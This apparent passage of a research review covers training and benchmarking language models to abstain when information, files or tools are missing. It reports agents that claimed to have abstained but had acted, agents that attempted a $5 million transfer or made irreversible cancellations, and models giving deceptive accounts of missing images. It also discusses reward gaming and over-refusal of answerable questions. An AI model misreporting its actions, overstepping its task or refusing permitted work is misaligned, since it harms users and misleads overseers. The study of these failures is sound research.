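All three studies use reinforcement learning, where examples the model has already mastered provide no signal. Parcalabescu's team instead trains Arthur on target responses, so an easy example still has a small effect and can help Arthur retain what it has learned. Outdated masks should therefore do less harm with this method.

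### An experiment that would settle the question

Masks allow a cleaner test than written text, because the same search can produce both old and new ones. The difference between them is then purely a matter of age. The experiment would train three versions of Arthur:

- **Fixed:** the starting model computes the masks for the whole run.
- **Every 50 steps:** a saved copy of Arthur computes the masks, and the current Arthur replaces that copy at steps 50, 100 and 150.
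- **Every step:** the current Arthur computes the masks.

All three versions can easily be run with equal compute. The preprint's runs last 200 steps of 128 examples, or 25,600 examples in total, so no example has to appear twice. Each version then needs exactly one mask search per example, and the versions differ only in which copy of Arthur performs the search. Fixed masks would reduce compute only if training repeated examples.

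The experiment would also be practical to run. For the smallest model, an ordinary fine-tuning step took the team 6 seconds and the search for sentence masks took another 3. If training on three contexts takes three times as long as training on one, a step would take about 21 seconds and a full run about 70 minutes. Five runs of each version, enough for a rough estimate of random variation, would then take 17.5 hours on the team's 64 GPUs. Searching for masks that hide individual tokens would take longer, at 22 seconds per step instead of 3.

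A single search produces both Merlin's and Morgana's masks, so the simplest design lets both go out of date together. If the three versions give different results, a second experiment should keep Merlin's masks current and let only Morgana's go out of date. Otherwise, Merlin's outdated masks could be causing the difference, as in the contract example where Merlin kept sending the written-notice clause.

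Each trained Arthur should then be tested against four Morganas: one computed from the starting model and one from each of the three trained Arthurs. If an Arthur is tested only against its own Morgana, a high score could mean either that the Arthur is robust or that the search found poor masks. Evaluators also have to confirm that the test masks removed the evidence before they score abstention. In the preprint's training setup, both the correct answer and an abstention count as acceptable on Morgana's contexts, because some of those contexts still contain enough evidence to answer.

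The last test would use naturally incomplete contexts, such as results from real searches that missed the document needed to answer the question. It would help show whether Arthur learned to detect missing evidence, since it may have learned to detect the masking instead. HotpotQA, one of the preprint's question sets, contains no unanswerable questions, so every unmasked document from that set came with an answer during training.

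The likely patterns of results would point to different decisions:

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| All three versions do equally well on every test | Compute the masks once |
| The fixed version does well on the starting model's masks and badly on newer ones | Update the masks |
| The version updated every step does badly on the starting model's masks | Mix old masks with new ones, because Arthur is forgetting |
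| Updated versions do better on masks but not on natural contexts | Change how the contexts are built before spending more on updates |

These comparisons only make sense if both generators have the same answer rate on sufficient contexts. The test sets also need to be larger than those in the studies above. If about 10% of responses are wrong, two versions tested on separate samples of 1,000 contexts could differ by 2.6 percentage points by chance. Testing both on the same contexts would usually narrow that margin.

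A fourth version with random masks would be useful. Hiding 60% of a document at random will often remove the decisive sentence too, and it requires no search. If that version did as well as the other three, there would be no need to compute Morgana's masks from Arthur.

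## Missing premises, files and tools

The experiments so far hide part of a document. A maths problem can also lack a condition needed to solve it, and a user can forget to attach the file they are asking about. An agent (a language model that uses tools such as web search or email) may lack a tool it needs and discover this only after it has started acting.

### Mathematics problems with a condition removed

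Someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, beginning with 1, and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17. The numbers must have run from 1 to 69, and the missing one is 7. Without the words "beginning with 1", four sets of numbers fit:

| Numbers on the board | Erased | Average of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 69 | 7 | 2,408 ÷ 68 |
| 10 to 61 | 40 | 1,806 ÷ 51 |
| 18 to 52 | 21 | 1,204 ÷ 34 |
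| 27 to 44 | 37 | 602 ÷ 17 |

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, gave the shortened problem to a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. After training that included unanswerable problems, the same model correctly replied "I don't know", although it reasoned that infinitely many combinations fit.

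To build the SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math) dataset, researchers asked o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to make competition problems unanswerable in one of five ways: delete a condition, make one vague, introduce an impossible one, ask about something the problem never mentions, or delete the question. The model could choose the method and could decline to edit a problem. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged about 87% of o3-mini's edits correct. The figure for GPT-4o was only 67%, and its faulty edits often left the problem answerable.

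Ordinary reinforcement learning for mathematics uses only problems with known answers and rewards only correct responses, so it encourages guessing, as exam-style scoring does. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 8% of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%. Three other models also abstained less, though all had started from modest rates.

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in six pairs of models, each with a reasoning version and an instruction-tuned version. The reasoning versions were better at answering than at abstaining, while the opposite was true of the instruction-tuned versions. The two versions in a pair can differ in more than reinforcement learning, so this comparison supports the explanation less directly than testing the same model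 before and after training.

To remedy this, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave 1 point for abstaining on those. The table compares models after ordinary reinforcement learning with models trained on the mixture. UMWP contains unanswerable word problems written by people, SelfAware contains factual questions that nobody can answer, and GSM8K contains ordinary school problems.

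| Model | Abstained, UMWP | Abstained, SelfAware | Abstained, SUM test | Correct, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% |

Accuracy fell more on harder problems. Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 55% to 47% on a 2023 American competition, although that test has only 40 problems. The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable examples, and when they made up 30% of the total, it abstained on about 90% of the unanswerable questions.

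The size of the share matters because this reward has the same break-even point as the one Park and colleagues give their answer generator. If a share $u$ of the training problems is unanswerable, and a model can't tell which ones but solves an answerable one with probability $k$, answering pays only when

$$k > \frac{u}{1-u}.$$

If a model can't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, and 10% are unanswerable, it should attempt any problem it has more than an 11% chance of solving. The threshold rises to 43% when 30% are unanswerable, and at 50% the model should never answer. Real models can partly distinguish the two kinds, so the effect is weaker in practice. Still, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% with no unanswerable examples to about 45% when they made up half the data.

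### Naming what is missing

"I don't know" leaves the user to work out what is missing. In the contract example, a more useful response would ask for the clause that sets the deadline. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to do this. One of the test problems defines $x$ and then asks for $x^2 + y$. A good response points out that $y$ is undefined, while a poor one abstains but asks for something irrelevant.

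Training had two stages. The model first learned from about 4,600 worked examples written by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. They covered mathematics, medicine, reading comprehension and other subjects. It then trained with GRPO on SUM problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. Apart from a point for using the right format, the rewards were:

| Problem | Response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answer | 1 |
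| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | Abstains and names the gap | 1 |
| Unanswerable | Abstains with the wrong explanation | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |

A small checking model compared each explanation with a reference, which makes abstention earn more reward for a model that understands the problem. Suppose the model would solve the problem if it is answerable. If the model can always name what is missing, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability that the problem is answerable is above 33%. If it never can, that threshold drops to 13%.

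Liang and colleagues tested versions of the model on their own questions:

| Version | Correct, answerable | "I don't know", answerable | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained and named the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Five examples in the prompt, no training | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Worked examples only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
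| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Both stages, no unanswerable problems | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Both stages | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

The worked examples matter most for the explanations, because without them the model learned to abstain but could rarely explain why. The table also makes the increase in abstention from training look less impressive, because putting five examples in the prompt achieved about 85% of it without any training.

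Liang and colleagues conclude that the method preserves performance on answerable questions. This is true compared with the untrained model, but a model trained without unanswerable problems answered 67.5% of the answerable questions correctly, about 10 points more than the model trained with the full method. The fully trained model also replied "I don't know" to one answerable question in five. Without the one-point penalty for such replies, the rate would have been 36.2%.

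### Stopping once the gap is found

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and they often notice that a problem is missing a condition but keep trying to solve it. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models needed at most about a quarter of their working to identify the gap, and spent much of the rest on things like repeated attempts at a solution. In a small study, 83 people took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, while the models tended to write more when information was missing.

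Their method, SURE-GRPO, rewards a model for stopping sooner. If the working has $n$ sentences and the first mention of missing information comes in sentence $k$, the reward is

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,\text{acc} - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n},$$

where acc is 1 for a correct answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model notices the gap in sentence 10. If it writes 30 more sentences and then abstains, it earns about 0.63. If it stops after two more, it earns about 0.92.

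Under this formula, a model could also score higher by delaying the remark until sentence 38 of 40. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for this and found that three models with about 4 billion parameters mentioned the gap at roughly the same point as before, and an 8-billion-parameter model mentioned it earlier.

They compared SURE with a reward for accuracy alone and one that subtracted points for length. The table gives averages over the four models, with length in tokens.

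| Reward | Length, unanswerable | Length, answerable | Change in accuracy, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| Accuracy and length | 243 | 275 | −9 points |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 points |

SURE shortened the reasoning by 53% on unanswerable problems and 35% on answerable ones. The paper's abstract gives an average gain in abstention of 14.7%, while its results section gives a rise of 17.5 percentage points.

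All three rewards improved abstention, including the one that barely shortened the reasoning. Shorter reasoning therefore isn't necessary for better abstention, and SURE's clearest benefit is that the trained model needs less compute to run. SURE's training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar problems.

### When an agent finds out too late

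A user asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancels the flight, then finds no suitable seat. It honestly reports that the rebooking failed, but the user no longer has a flight.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this kind of failure, with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other task changes one thing about the request, the environment or the tools, so that the agent should decline or ask for clarification. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. One that always acts or always abstains therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random would average at most 25%.

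The benchmark covers eight scenarios. In the first five, the agent can spot the problem from the request and the list of tools. In the last three, it can find out only by using a tool. These are the scores of the two best models and OpenAI's highest-scoring one:

| Scenario | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail in the request | 69.4% | 55.3% | 60.5% |
| Ambiguous action | 33.3% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
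| Conflicting instructions | 63.5% | 68.6% | 40.6% |
| High-stakes action | 53.3% | 48.1% | 43.3% |
| No suitable tool | 96.7% | 80.0% | 75.4% |
| Tool fails | 49.2% | 66.3% | 76.1% |
| Conflicting evidence | 36.7% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Risk emerges during the task | 74.2% | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| Average | 59.5% | 59.4% | 52.5% |

Each scenario has only 30 to 39 pairs and each agent tried every task once, so one pair changes a score by about three points. The average score across all 17 models, 45.7%, is more reliable. The models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have acted on, but only 59.1% of those they should have abstained from.

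Models did best with missing or broken tools and worst with conflicting evidence, such as a file labelled 2024 that the official register lists as 2025. Discovering the problem late was not what made a scenario hard. In the three scenarios where the problem appears during the task, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned the warning sign, so the agent had the information it needed but continued.

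Liu and colleagues checked both what each agent did and what it told the user. On the tasks that called for abstention, 59.9% of runs passed and 19.7% went ahead without objecting. In another 17.8%, the agent took no harmful action but never told the user that it was declining. In the remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, the agent claimed to have abstained but had acted or produced a finished deliverable. In one task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

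A training reward based only on the final message would count the cancelled flight as a success if the agent then apologised and asked what to do next. The reward therefore has to depend on the record of tool calls as well, with no credit for abstaining after an irreversible step. Liu and colleagues already record tool calls in their environments, but they used the environments only for testing.

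An external check can also block an agent's action. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian for a checkpoint that stops a tool call when information, verification or authority is missing. The agent then asks the user, runs a limited check or hands the task over. This resembles the external thresholds for answers, but it must run before each consequential action.

### What developers train and test

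OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training the model on tasks it could not complete and rewarding it for admitting this. Some coding tasks lacked network or hardware access or were too large to finish. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the tools or made them return errors, or removed important content from the request, such as an image the user was asking about.

The company then compared the reasoning version of GPT-5 with its predecessor, o3. A response counted as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's actions or internal reasoning, for example by describing an image that wasn't there.

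| Test | Measure | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart questions with the image removed | Deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| Web questions with broken browsing tools | Deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | Deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench | Abstained when it should | 44% | 53% |

The improvements are large, but none of these tests would detect a model claiming that something is missing when it is present. A model that always claimed the image was missing would score perfectly on the first test. Detecting this error requires asking the same questions with the image attached, as in the paired tasks for agents. The two models also differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of this training.

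These figures date from August 2025. In its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI reports that it still tests for these behaviours and now also tests for the opposite problem, asking for unnecessary confirmation. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, fills in routine gaps from context, asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user on consequential decisions. That is a sensible goal for an agent, but the description is OpenAI's own.

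AgentAbstain, an outside evaluation, compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on pairs of tasks, counting only pairs where the model completed the task it should act on. When no suitable tool was available, Claude Opus 4.7 abstained every time and GPT-5.5 abstained 77.8% of the time. When a tool failed, Claude abstained 96.2% of the time and GPT-5.5 92.9%. When the request was missing a detail, the rates were 73.0% for Claude and 71.2% for GPT-5.5. Each model ran in its own developer's software, which may account for part of the difference.

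### Does abstention carry over from one gap to another?

Shi and colleagues' results show the largest apparent transfer. After training on unanswerable maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 94% of the unanswerable factual questions, compared with 1% after ordinary reinforcement learning. They take this as evidence that the model learned to reason about the limits of its knowledge, but every answerable question in their tests was mathematical, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything outside mathematics would have scored just as well.

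The smallest model, trained on the same 10% mixture, hardly learned to abstain on mathematics, yet its abstention on factual questions rose from 16% to 35%. That rise probably didn't come from a general skill learned from problems with missing conditions.

Liang and colleagues provide a fairer test because they also used Abstain-QA, a benchmark that includes answerable questions and that their model never saw in training. Abstention on its unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, while "I don't know" responses to the answerable ones rose only from 15.3% to 16.8%, and accuracy barely changed. The model therefore became better at telling the two kinds apart, but the 10.1-point rise in abstention on unanswerable questions was only about a sixth of the 58.7-point gain on their own test. Its training also covered many subjects, so the result doesn't show that training on mathematics alone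 would have been enough.

OpenAI's results fit the same pattern. The rate of deceptive responses fell by 30 to 78 percentage points on tests that closely resembled the training tasks, while abstention on the broader AbstentionBench rose by only 9 points. The two changes are only roughly comparable because they use different measures.

None of these studies trained a model only on incomplete text and then tested it as an agent with missing files or failing tools. Liang and colleagues say it is unclear whether their model's behaviour would carry over to settings with tools. Researchers could test for this transfer by running the same model on the paired agent tasks before and after training it on stripped documents. If the model learned to check what a task requires, it should abstain more often when a file or tool is missing and still complete the matching tasks where everything is available.
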